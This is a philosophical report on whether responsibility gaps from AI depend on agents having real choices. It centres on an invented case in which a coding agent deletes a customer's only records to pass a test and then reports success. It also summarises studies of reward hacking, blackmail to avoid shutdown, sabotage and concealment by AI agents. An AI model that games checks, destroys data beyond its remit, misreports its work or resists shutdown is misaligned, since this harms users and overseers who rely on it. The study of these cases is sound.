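# Responsibility gaps and whether they depend on AI agents having choices of their own

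## What a responsibility gap is and what it means for an agent to choose

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to warrant holding someone responsible, but no one is responsible to the degree it warrants. Philosophers discuss such gaps in relation to governments, companies and committees, and have extended the discussion to artificial intelligence since Andreas Matthias applied the idea to learning machines in 2004. Matthias argued that people cannot fairly be blamed for what they can neither predict nor control. Some philosophers accept that AI systems create such gaps, while others think there is always some person to hold responsible. Much of the disagreement is about what the machine itself does when it causes a harm. People readily say that an AI agent "chose" or "decided" to do something, and whether, and in what sense, that is true affects who can be to blame.

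*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) describes a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that the leading theories can assign and the amount that robust intuitions demand. So a gap can exist even where several people are partly to blame. A common illustration is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but the courts penalised nobody on a scale that seemed to fit the deaths. If a storm drowned as many people even though everyone had taken proper precautions, there would be no gap, however much the bereaved wanted a culprit, because nobody in the debate thinks it reasonable to hold someone morally responsible in such a case.

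There is also no responsibility gap when someone is to blame but has got away. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) give the example of stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. The ferry case is commonly used to illustrate a gap, but they put it in much the same class, because they think several people were responsible and the difficulty was working out how much responsibility each one had.

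### A coding agent deletes a customer's records

In an invented case, a software firm keeps accounts for small businesses, and its engineers use a coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. A new release is failing an automated test, and an engineer tells the agent to get the release through. The test fails because one customer's records are in an old format that the new code cannot read. The agent could rewrite the code, which would take many steps, or stop and ask. Instead, it deletes the records, a few minutes after opening a file in which an employee had written that they were the customer's only copy. The test passes, and the agent reports that the release is ready.

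Leaving the agent aside, three parties contributed to the loss:

- The developer trained the model and sells the agent. It knew from its own trials that the agent now and then removes an obstacle that it ought to repair. It had trained the agent against this, and it warned buyers to restrict what the agent could delete. It knew nothing about this firm's systems.
- The firm installed the agent and set its permissions. Its managers had read the warning and gave the agent access only to a test database, which they believed to hold made-up data. They did not know that a migration two years earlier had left one customer's real records there.
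- The engineer gave the task. She knew that the agent nearly always dealt with failing tests by editing code. She did not know that real records were within its reach, and her instruction did not mention deletion one way or the other.

People could disagree about whether any of them took enough care, and small changes to the facts would change the verdict. If the engineer had watched the agent delete something similar the week before, most people would readily blame her. If the managers had inspected the database that morning and a fault had hidden the real records from them, it would be hard to blame them at all.

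### Culpability, answerability and liability

"Who is responsible for the lost records?" has several correct answers, because the word has several meanings.

Causal responsibility is the weakest kind of responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a scientist carrying a glass tube of toxin through a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is only causally responsible for the deaths. If the same scientist belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is morally responsible as well. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that moral responsibility always requires some causal involvement, in a broad sense that includes giving an order, but that people are often causally involved without being morally responsible.

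In the coding case, many parts of the system are causally responsible for the deletion. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers only this kind of responsibility in AI agents, setting aside which outcomes are good or bad. It divides an agent into a coordinating program, the language model behind it and the tools it calls, each with its own author, and holds each component responsible for what it accepts from the components before it. On this account, the database settings are responsible for allowing the deletion. Knowing this helps an engineer repair the system, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to resent the settings.

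A person is culpable for an act or its outcome when it would be fair to blame them for it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) ties culpability to intention, knowledge or control, and to the absence of a justification or excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them; and freedom to choose how to act. The engineer plainly has a causal connection to the outcome. Her excuse, if she has one, is that she could not reasonably have known what the agent would do or whose data it would affect. A person can also be culpable without being blamed, since the fault may be too slight for anyone to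 bother.

To be answerable for an outcome is to owe an explanation or justification for it, whether or not one is to blame. Someone at the firm owes the customer an account of what happened to the records even if everyone there took every reasonable care. Some philosophers hope to dissolve apparent gaps by finding a person who can at least give reasons. Da Silva doubts that this works in general, because an explanation does not obviously meet a demand for redress. This report uses "answerability" because "accountability" has different senses in the literature. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" for the duty to explain oneself, while much of the work that Da Silva surveys uses "accountability" for openness to blame.

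Liability is a legal duty to pay or be sanctioned for a harm, and some legal regimes impose it without fault. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests strict liability for some AI systems, similar to that in the food industry. Owners or operators would have to pay for harm their system does even if nobody could show fault, negligence or intention on their part. The customer might then be fully compensated even though nobody was culpable, so the gap in blame would remain.

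Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps that AI can open: in culpability, in moral accountability (people's capacity to explain their conduct to one another), in public accountability (the duty of public agents to explain theirs to a public forum) and in active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals). Culpability is the main concern here because it is the gap Matthias described and the one where it matters most whether the machine chose. There is also some reason to treat it separately. Da Silva objects that the four gaps have different causes and may need different remedies, so a rule requiring AI systems to be explainable could improve public accountability without narrowing the culpability gap.

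### What makes an agent fit to be held responsible

Even if no person is culpable for the deleted records, it does not follow that the agent is. The agent would also have to be the kind of thing that can be blamed. List gives the example of a hurricane, which does not become responsible for the damage merely because no human is.

Philip Pettit set out what the right sort of thing is in "Responsibility Incorporated", a 2007 article on whether companies can bear blame over and above their staff. An agent is fit to be held responsible, on Pettit's account, when it meets three conditions:

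1. It is an autonomous agent facing a value-relevant choice, that is, a choice among options that differ in being good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge how the options compare in value.
3. It has the control it needs to choose on the basis of that judgment.

Pettit has since added that an agent is exempt from blame if it completely lacks the ability to judge, or to act on its judgment, and can plead an excuse if it has that ability only in part.

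The first condition requires that something of moral importance depend on what the agent does, and that the agent be autonomous. Pettit thinks that only the autonomy is in doubt. Companies obviously face choices between better and worse courses, and the hard question is whether a company forms its own judgments or merely passes on those of its members. The coding agent's case is similar. Destroying a customer's only copy is clearly worse than stopping to ask, but one can seriously doubt whether the agent was an autonomous party to that choice or only the means by which other people's choices took effect.

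The word "autonomous" can mislead here because computer scientists and moral philosophers use it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that computer scientists tend to call a system autonomous when it can carry out complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods without human involvement. Moral philosophers mean something closer to acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motivations, with the capacity to control one's behaviour. The coding agent is autonomous in the computer scientist's sense, since it worked through the task with nobody watching, but we can infer very little from that about whether it meets Pettit's condition.

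Pettit's list has later versions. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, a paper on the blame that groups can bear, takes its conditions from List and Pettit's joint work, which calls the first one "normative significance". In 2021 List reworded the conditions again, with both companies and AI systems in mind. The agent must have moral agency, the capacity to make normative judgments about its choices and to respond appropriately to them. It must have knowledge, either the information it needs for those judgments or reasonable access to it. And it must have the control it needs to choose between its options.

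Much of the content is the same, but the two sets of conditions treat choice differently. Pettit begins with a choice that the agent faces, so anyone applying his conditions has to ask whether there is one. List begins with a capacity that the agent has. His conditions still refer to judgments about the agent's "choices" and control over its "options", but they take for granted that the agent has choices. This hardly matters for an adult human being, but for a language model it assumes a large part of what is in dispute. Pettit's older wording is the better guide because it makes the assumption explicit.

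### Three senses of "choice"

The sentence "the agent chose to delete the records" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

Saying that an agent chose something may mean only that a mechanism selected an output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling procedure picks one. The procedure may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random from a shortlist of probable ones, so that the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. A procedure like this selected the tokens that made up the delete command. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such selection falls well short of what responsibility requires, because a random draw makes the output less predictable but does not give it an author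 who stands behind it. People can still judge the output as correct or incorrect, good or bad, but a bad output is no evidence that anything chose it. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is giving a wrong reading, but as Keshet points out, we take it to be malfunctioning, not to have made a mistake.

On a stronger reading, choosing means that an intentional agent picked an option in light of its goals. List's 2021 paper defines an intentional agent as an entity with states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and a capacity to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to the kitchen fits this definition, as do many animals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) spells out what we assume when we explain behaviour in this way: the agent had several options, evaluated them in light of its goals, and took one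 on that basis. The evaluation need not be slow or reflective. For the agent to control what it does, its goals and beliefs must also make a difference to the action. The coding agent would have left the records alone if it had not had the goal of passing the test, and would have deleted them again in similar circumstances if it still had that goal.

These two readings are compatible. A hand going up in a committee is the effect of neurons firing and is also a vote, and List argues that the description in terms of neurons does not make the description in terms of voting false. If that is right, pointing out that the coding agent was sampling tokens is not enough to show that it lacked goals. It would be just as hasty to infer that it had real goals only because talking about them is convenient.

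The most demanding reading is that the agent made a normatively significant choice of its own. The options must differ in being good or bad, right or wrong, and the choice must be attributable to the agent, not only to those who built or instructed it. Either element can be present without the other. A chess program deciding between a knight move and a bishop move may be pursuing a goal, but nothing of moral importance depends on it. If the engineer had instead written a short script to delete the records at midnight, the stakes would have been just as high, but the choice would have been entirely hers. A capable agent falls somewhere between the script and a human colleague. It is hard to say where because, as Courtenage (2023) recognises in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, a machine might choose and yet do so from beliefs and desires that its designers gave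 it.

Even a choice of this last kind would not make the agent culpable. A guard dog that bites a visitor has picked an option in light of its goals, biting was worse than not biting, and it seems natural to attribute the bite to the dog and not just to its trainer. But the dog cannot judge that biting is wrong, so it fails Pettit's second condition and nobody seriously blames it. Similarly, a machine might choose enough for its harms to count as things it did, yet be unable to bear the blame for them. Johannes Himmelreich includes an agent of roughly this sort in his definition of a responsibility gap, while Matthias's argument starts from what people can predict and control. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap is a different moral problem depending on which conception of AI agency one starts from. So to say whether the customer's loss leaves a responsibility gap, we first have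 to decide in which of these senses, if any, a gap requires the coding agent to have chosen to delete the records.

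## The argument from lost human control

Matthias's original argument depends on how much the people around the coding agent could know and control, not on whether the agent chose anything in any of these senses. *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how we already assign responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because she can learn from it what the device will do in normal use and so handle it predictably. If she burns her house down with a perfectly good candle, she is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody's understanding of how to use a candle includes explosions. Responsibility goes with control in both cases, and Matthias thinks that often nobody has enough control over learning machines.

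His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible only if she had control, in a suitable sense, over her behaviour and its consequences.
2. She has that control only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely select one of a suitable set of alternatives on the basis of those facts.
3. A growing class of machines change their own rules of operation while in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control what they will do in a given situation.
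4. So it is unjust to hold the makers or the operators responsible for what these machines do.
5. Our traditional practice offers no one else, since it holds the operator or the manufacturer responsible, or else nobody.
6. Society will not give these machines up, so the gap will remain and grow.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. He counts a person as responsible if she should be able to explain herself or if she is a proper target of resentment or praise. The argument is much more convincing for culpability than for answerability or liability, which do not always require control.

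### The rover and the elevator

Matthias first imagines a NASA technician steering a Mars rover by radio. A sandstorm obscures the view, signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society would bear the cost.

He then gives the rover a navigation system that learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, the rover stores a video image of it with an estimate of how hard it was to cross. When it meets similar-looking ground, it uses the estimate to work out whether to go around. The rover falls into a hole again, but this time no command from the operator led it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound, since similar terrain generally looks similar, and that it was correctly implemented. The programmer can add that the rover steered by information it had gathered on Mars, which was never part of the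 original program.

The adaptive elevator learns the traffic patterns of a high-rise office building and adjusts itself to keep waiting times down. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the elevator will approach the best overall waiting time in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it matters a good deal to the argument.

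The elevator case tests the argument better than the rover case does. Distance and delay would excuse the rover's operator even if the rover had learned nothing, as the sandstorm case shows. Nobody is far from the elevator, so any excuse has to come from the elevator's learning.

### What programmers lose at each step

Matthias describes a gradual loss of control across a sequence of programming techniques. A programmer who writes every statement by hand can inspect the whole program, explain how it works and change any line, so she is responsible for every error. Symbolic systems, such as expert systems used to diagnose faults in motors, store facts and rules in readable form and use a search procedure to find which rules apply. The programmer gives up control over the order in which things happen, but Matthias doesn't think this matters much, because the programmer can still read and correct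 the rules.

A neural network stores what it has learned in a large number of numerical weights, not in rules that a programmer can read. She can find out what it has or hasn't learned only by giving it test inputs and watching the results. Even those tests become unreliable if the system uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, and keeps learning in use, because it will have changed slightly since she tested it. She also has to permit errors. For example, if a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, an elevator system has to learn by trial and error to send idle cars there to wait, and then to stop sending them when the conference ends.

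Genetic programming varies and recombines programs and keeps the ones that do best. The designer of a neural network still decides its architecture and what its inputs and outputs mean, but in genetic programming the machine produces the program itself, so the designer loses that control too. Mobile agents, which may be programs that search the internet or robots that clean a floor, act where their maker cannot see them, so she may hear of a fault too late to intervene.

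These losses don't all support premise 3 equally. People predict their colleagues' behaviour fairly reliably without seeing inside their heads, so an unreadable network might still be predictable. Distance prevents a maker from stepping in, but not necessarily from foreseeing what will happen. Learning in use supports the premise most, because it undermines the testing that would otherwise make up for not being able to read the weights.

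### The machine's part in the argument

None of the premises requires the machine to have choices of its own. Premise 2 requires the human maker or operator to be capable of free selection, and premise 3 requires only that the machine's behaviour depend on changes that people can neither foresee nor control. Matthias declines to discuss whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence, because the gap "concerns the human part of the human–machine relationship". He also sets determinism aside, because society faces the same practical problem in assigning responsibility whether or not determinism is true.

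Yet he also writes that "a decision taken by the machine's control software itself" put the rover in the hole, and he concludes that some errors belong to the machine and not to its designer or operator. The loss of human control does not depend on calling this a decision. If we replace "decision" with "output", the operator still gave no command and the programmer still could not have known what the rover would learn on Mars. For control to be lost, it is enough that a mechanism computed a direction from stored data, which is choice only in the weakest sense.

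The wording might matter elsewhere, though. A harm leaves a gap only if it seems to call for someone to be responsible, and Matthias treats the sandstorm case as an accident. The learning rover is lost in much the same way, also through nobody's fault, so it is unclear why its loss is a gap and not a second accident. One possible answer is that the rover decided to drive there, and decisions invite blame in a way that weather does not. That would bring the machine's choices back into the argument. Robert Sparrow gave them a much larger part when he wrote about autonomous weapons in 2007.

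Matthias's text suggests another answer. We are used to holding an operator or a manufacturer responsible when a machine does damage, and learning machines disrupt that practice. People build, sell and benefit from these machines, so we may expect one of those people to take responsibility whether or not the machine decided anything. This answer seems sufficient for the elevator, since hardly anyone would blame the elevator itself. It works less well for the rover, whose loss hurts only its owner and may not call for blame at all.

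### How far developers control current models

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and AI has changed a great deal since 2004. Matthias's elevator retrains itself while it carries passengers, whereas most language models in use today keep the same weights after release, however many people use them. In the coding case, the model that deleted the customer's records could have had the same weights as the one its developer had tested. This restores some of the control that Matthias thought was disappearing, because a developer can test a fixed model thousands of times before selling it.

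The unpredictability that remains comes mainly from training and context. Developers try to produce a model's tendencies with examples and rewards rather than writing them down, and they cannot simply inspect the weights to see whether they have succeeded. The model's conduct then also depends on everything it is given, such as instructions, files and messages from other agents. For the length of a task, this material plays a role similar to that of the rover's stored images on Mars.

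Context can have a very large effect on how an agent behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments involved more than 20,000 agents and used six of the most capable models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Testing such agents only one at a time would have given a developer a poor idea of how they behave in a team.

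The most detailed evidence on training comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025, its researchers found that models from across the industry sometimes did serious wrong in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why Claude did this and how to stop it. They attribute it largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools. When Claude had to act as an agent, it seems to have relied on expectations about AI from its general training text, including science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

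Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, and training on the best of these lowered the rate to about 3%. A dataset about a tenth of the size did at least as well, even though the assistant in it faced no temptation itself and only advised a user who did. In another experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

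These large effects make it difficult to see developers as bystanders to what their models do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of misconduct, including deception. The best methods reduced all ten, carried over to tests that the agents had not trained against, and did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. So a developer might gain control over a model's conduct while its own staff do less of the work. This resembles the extra layer between programmer and product that Matthias described in genetic programming.

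But training a model out of a known failure may tell the developer little about how it will behave elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained directly on cases like those in the tests, the model's results on separate audits did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but its blackmail score alone made it look safer than it was. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, which limits how well they can predict the results in new settings. Anthropic reported that agents in later workplace simulations altered records and hid a code change.

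Developers can also have trouble explaining why a model acted as it did. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models changed its plans, but gives no experimental results. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the company increasingly needed to investigate what had caused this. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, since newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. If a developer has to investigate afterwards to learn why its model did something, it probably could not have foreseen that act in detail, though it might have foreseen that the model would sometimes do things of that kind.

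Developers and their customers can now look up measurements of such tendencies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes a run much like the coding case. In that run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

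Differences this large suggest that developers' decisions matter a great deal, though the tests don't isolate which decisions caused them. The individual figures are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even with an exact rate, no one could use it to predict which run will go wrong.

Operators also have some influence through the instructions they give. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that telling models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and warning them of the consequences, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Sometimes a clearer request is enough. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told an OpenAI model that it was being tested on its ability at chess, and it used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the program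 in none of five attempts. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the engineer in the coding case might have prevented the deletion by mentioning deletion in the instructions.

For current models, then, premise 3 is roughly true of particular acts and much less true of general tendencies. The developer in the coding case knew that its agent tended to remove obstacles, but not that it would delete this customer's records. Matthias anticipated the point about tendencies and dismissed it in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of elevators perform within 1% of their best, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. His dismissal seems hasty, because knowing the odds of an error can be enough to make someone negligent, even if they aren't certain it will happen.

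### Whether unpredictability is an excuse

Even if premise 3 were true without qualification, the argument would face Christian List's objection that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park cannot predict whether it will attack anyone, but its unpredictability is a reason to blame him, since he knew about it when he opened the cage. Similarly, the elevator's manufacturer could not control the half-hour wait, but it could control whether to sell an elevator that would keep changing after the sale. If we are judging the sale, the manufacturer may have all the knowledge and freedom that premise 2 requires.

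Matthias replies that there may have been no safer machine to sell. He argues that society needs learning machines because tasks such as planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify. Most citizens, he adds, would not accept leaving these tasks undone. Human supervision won't always help either. A machine may have information that its operator lacks, or it may work too fast for the operator to follow, as when one system controls sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building.

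If he is right about this, the manufacturer has a defence, but not the one the argument began with. When a risky machine is the only way to do something that has to be done, a person who deploys it with care is justified in taking the risk. That justification clears her of blame, and the loss of control explains only why there was a risk to justify. So premise 6 has to supply this justification as well as show that the gap will last. Without premise 6, premises 1 to 4 leave makers and operators open to blame for putting such a machine into use.

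The strength of the defence depends on the machine. It is strong for the rover, because nobody can steer around a hole with a twenty-minute delay. It is weaker for the elevator, because simpler controls would mean longer waits, which people tolerate. It is weaker still for the coding agent, because the software firm could have had a programmer handle the old format by hand, or kept the agent and required a person to approve every deletion. Matthias points out that if every machine could have a human expert supervising it, nobody would need the machine. That is a fair objection to checking everything an agent does, but a firm can require approval only for the few actions it cannot undo.

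Matthias writes that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology when it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, and that it can spread the cost of accidents through taxes and insurance. In the coding case, a developer decided to sell the agent and a firm decided to install it, both for commercial reasons, without any such decision by society. Matthias later put more emphasis on companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

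## The argument that needs a machine acting on its own

Unlike Matthias's argument, Sparrow's in *Killer Robots* (2007) depends on the machine's choices. He imagines a military aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. In his example, the aircraft knows what it is doing and has reasons for it, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers. It has not mistaken its target or misunderstood its orders. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one here.

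Sparrow thinks that a war can be just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Accidents happen in every war, and he doesn't think that each one makes a war unjust.

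### Programmer, commander and machine

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it accepts that risk. More importantly for Sparrow, an autonomous weapon learns from its experience and can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

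Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. Sparrow agrees if the weapon is merely unreliable. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that shells may land off target, and is responsible when they do. But people buy "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more often than artillery does, so the autonomy of these weapons must involve more than being hard to predict. Unlike artillery, they choose their own targets. The officer's orders influence that choice but do not determine it, and Sparrow concludes that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for what the machine chose.

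That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that we can hold something morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, restrain it or destroy it, but a grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that it was "suffering" from friction in its gears. The robot would have to suffer in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and an army would have to count it among the soldiers it was trying to spare by using machines. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

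The same reasoning also appears in policy debates. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) applies it to criminal law, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon could not understand that it was being punished, that its commander would rarely have had the specific intention a conviction requires, and that its programmer might not even have foreseen the crime.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, think he overlooks the option of having someone of high enough rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would be fairer to the officer, who would have volunteered, and it would give the relatives of the dead someone to question. But merely agreeing beforehand to take the blame probably does not make someone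 culpable for the act.

### Why unpredictability is not enough

Sparrow's argument depends on the view that an agent acts autonomously when its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends, and that nobody else can be responsible for such actions. So the more autonomous a weapon is, the less we can blame the people around it, even if it is also becoming more reliable. He gives the example of sending a child to assassinate someone. This might kill the target more reliably than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child could still decide to do something else.

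This makes Sparrow's version harder than Matthias's to answer with better engineering. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute, points out that human decisions in battle have always been opaque. An AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, which gives investigators evidence for holding a commander to account. This is a good reply to the worry that nobody will be able to find out what went wrong, but it does not answer Sparrow, because a perfect record of the bombing would show that the aircraft chose to do it.

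But Sparrow's view about autonomy seems too strong. If a soldier murders a prisoner, we can blame the soldier and also the officer who encouraged him, or who sent him knowing he would do it. One person's free choice does not generally clear everyone else of blame. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked participants about invented cases from driving, medicine and the military, and found that blaming one agent lowered the blame they gave to another, whether the agents were human or machine. Sparrow's premise therefore matches how people tend to assign blame, but the soldier case suggests that this tendency is sometimes a mistake.

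A weaker premise is more defensible, namely that the machine's choices explain why the harm seems to call for a culprit. On this reading, those choices do not excuse the people involved. Suppose that the officer had every reason to trust the soldier. Then we would not blame the officer for the murder, mainly because he could not have expected it. The soldier's choice makes the death a murder rather than an accident, and so something for which someone should be to blame. If a machine takes the soldier's place, the officer may be just as innocent and the death may still look like a wrong that something chose to commit, but there is nobody to blame for it.

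Apparent choices may be enough to make people want a culprit. In 2016, the legal philosopher John Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but can find no culpable wrongdoer. Da Silva distinguishes this from a responsibility gap, which exists because nobody is responsible enough, whether or not anyone wants revenge. A retribution gap also requires less of the machine, since people only need to see it as a wrongdoer. Meier and colleagues found that breaking a norm increased blame for machines as much as for people. People might therefore want to punish the robot to some extent, but that would not show that it deserved punishment.

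### Himmelreich's definition

In 2019 Johannes Himmelreich made the machine's agency part of the definition of a responsibility gap. On his account, as Da Silva reports it, a gap exists if and only if three things are true:

1. A merely minimal agent does something.
2. No one is responsible for it.
3. If a human person had done it, that person would be responsible for it.

A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what it does. Himmelreich thinks autonomous weapons are agents of this kind. His second condition is stricter than the definition of a gap used so far, because it rules out cases where people are partly responsible but not responsible enough.

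The first condition separates responsibility gaps from natural disasters. If a landslide buries a house, no one may be responsible, though a person who had caused the landslide on purpose would be. This meets the second and third conditions, so without the first, every such landslide would be a responsibility gap. The first condition excludes the landslide because it is not an agent and did not do anything. It would also exclude Matthias's elevator if the elevator is only a mechanism that adjusts itself, however little control anyone has over it.

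Da Silva's account excludes natural disasters without any condition about agency, since it counts only reasonable demands for someone to be responsible. This leaves open whether a machine without agency could cause a gap. Himmelreich's definition settles that question, but it is too broad. He concedes in a note that it seems to cover animals. If a guard dog gets through a fence its owner had carefully maintained and bites a visitor, the case may meet all three conditions, yet few people would say that our moral practices had broken down.

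Himmelreich defined the gap, but he thinks autonomous weapons don't have to produce one, because the commander can be responsible. In his example, a drone on patrol mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. On his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. She does not control the bombing of these particular soldiers, since in similar situations the drone would have bombed someone else, or no one. But she does control whether the drone goes on patrol, and so whether anyone is at risk of being bombed by it.

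Himmelreich thinks control over the risk is enough. He imagines a killer who operates a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer can't control which of them dies, but this is no defence. The killer wants someone to die, whereas the commander does not want to bomb people who are surrendering, so Himmelreich adds a case with better intentions. The head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. She may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to explain why she took the risk. The drone's commander is in a similar position. Himmelreich thinks it makes little difference whether the drone misidentified its targets or, as in Sparrow's story, meant to kill people it should have spared, because a commander can foresee both risks.

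However, Himmelreich uses "responsibility" to include answerability. He says that whether the commander is also blameworthy depends on her evidence and the duties of her role. If she took a reasonable risk, he has shown that someone is answerable for the deaths but not that anyone is culpable, so there could still be a gap in culpability.

### Tool or agent

A critic can present defenders of responsibility gaps with a dilemma in which neither case leaves a gap. If the machine makes no choices of its own, it is a tool, and the people who make and use it are responsible for what it does. If it makes its own choices in the fullest sense, the machine itself is responsible.

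Robillard argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) that if the weapon is not an agent "in the morally relevant sense", responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If none of them could have known, the harm was a genuine accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, Robillard argues, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, just as any person involved would. Robillard developed the argument in the article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), which accuses Sparrow and others of incoherently describing a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them.

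Robillard himself thinks the weapon is probably not an agent. He compares its software to the procedures of a large institution, and thinks it makes no moral difference whether a computer or a building full of office workers carries them out. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) also takes the first side of the dilemma, treating these weapons as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions. Robillard adds that talk of gaps is dangerous because it encourages designers and officers to feel detached from the results of their work. If the weapons really were agents, he argues, it would also distract us from the possibility that we wrong them by reprogramming them or switching them off.

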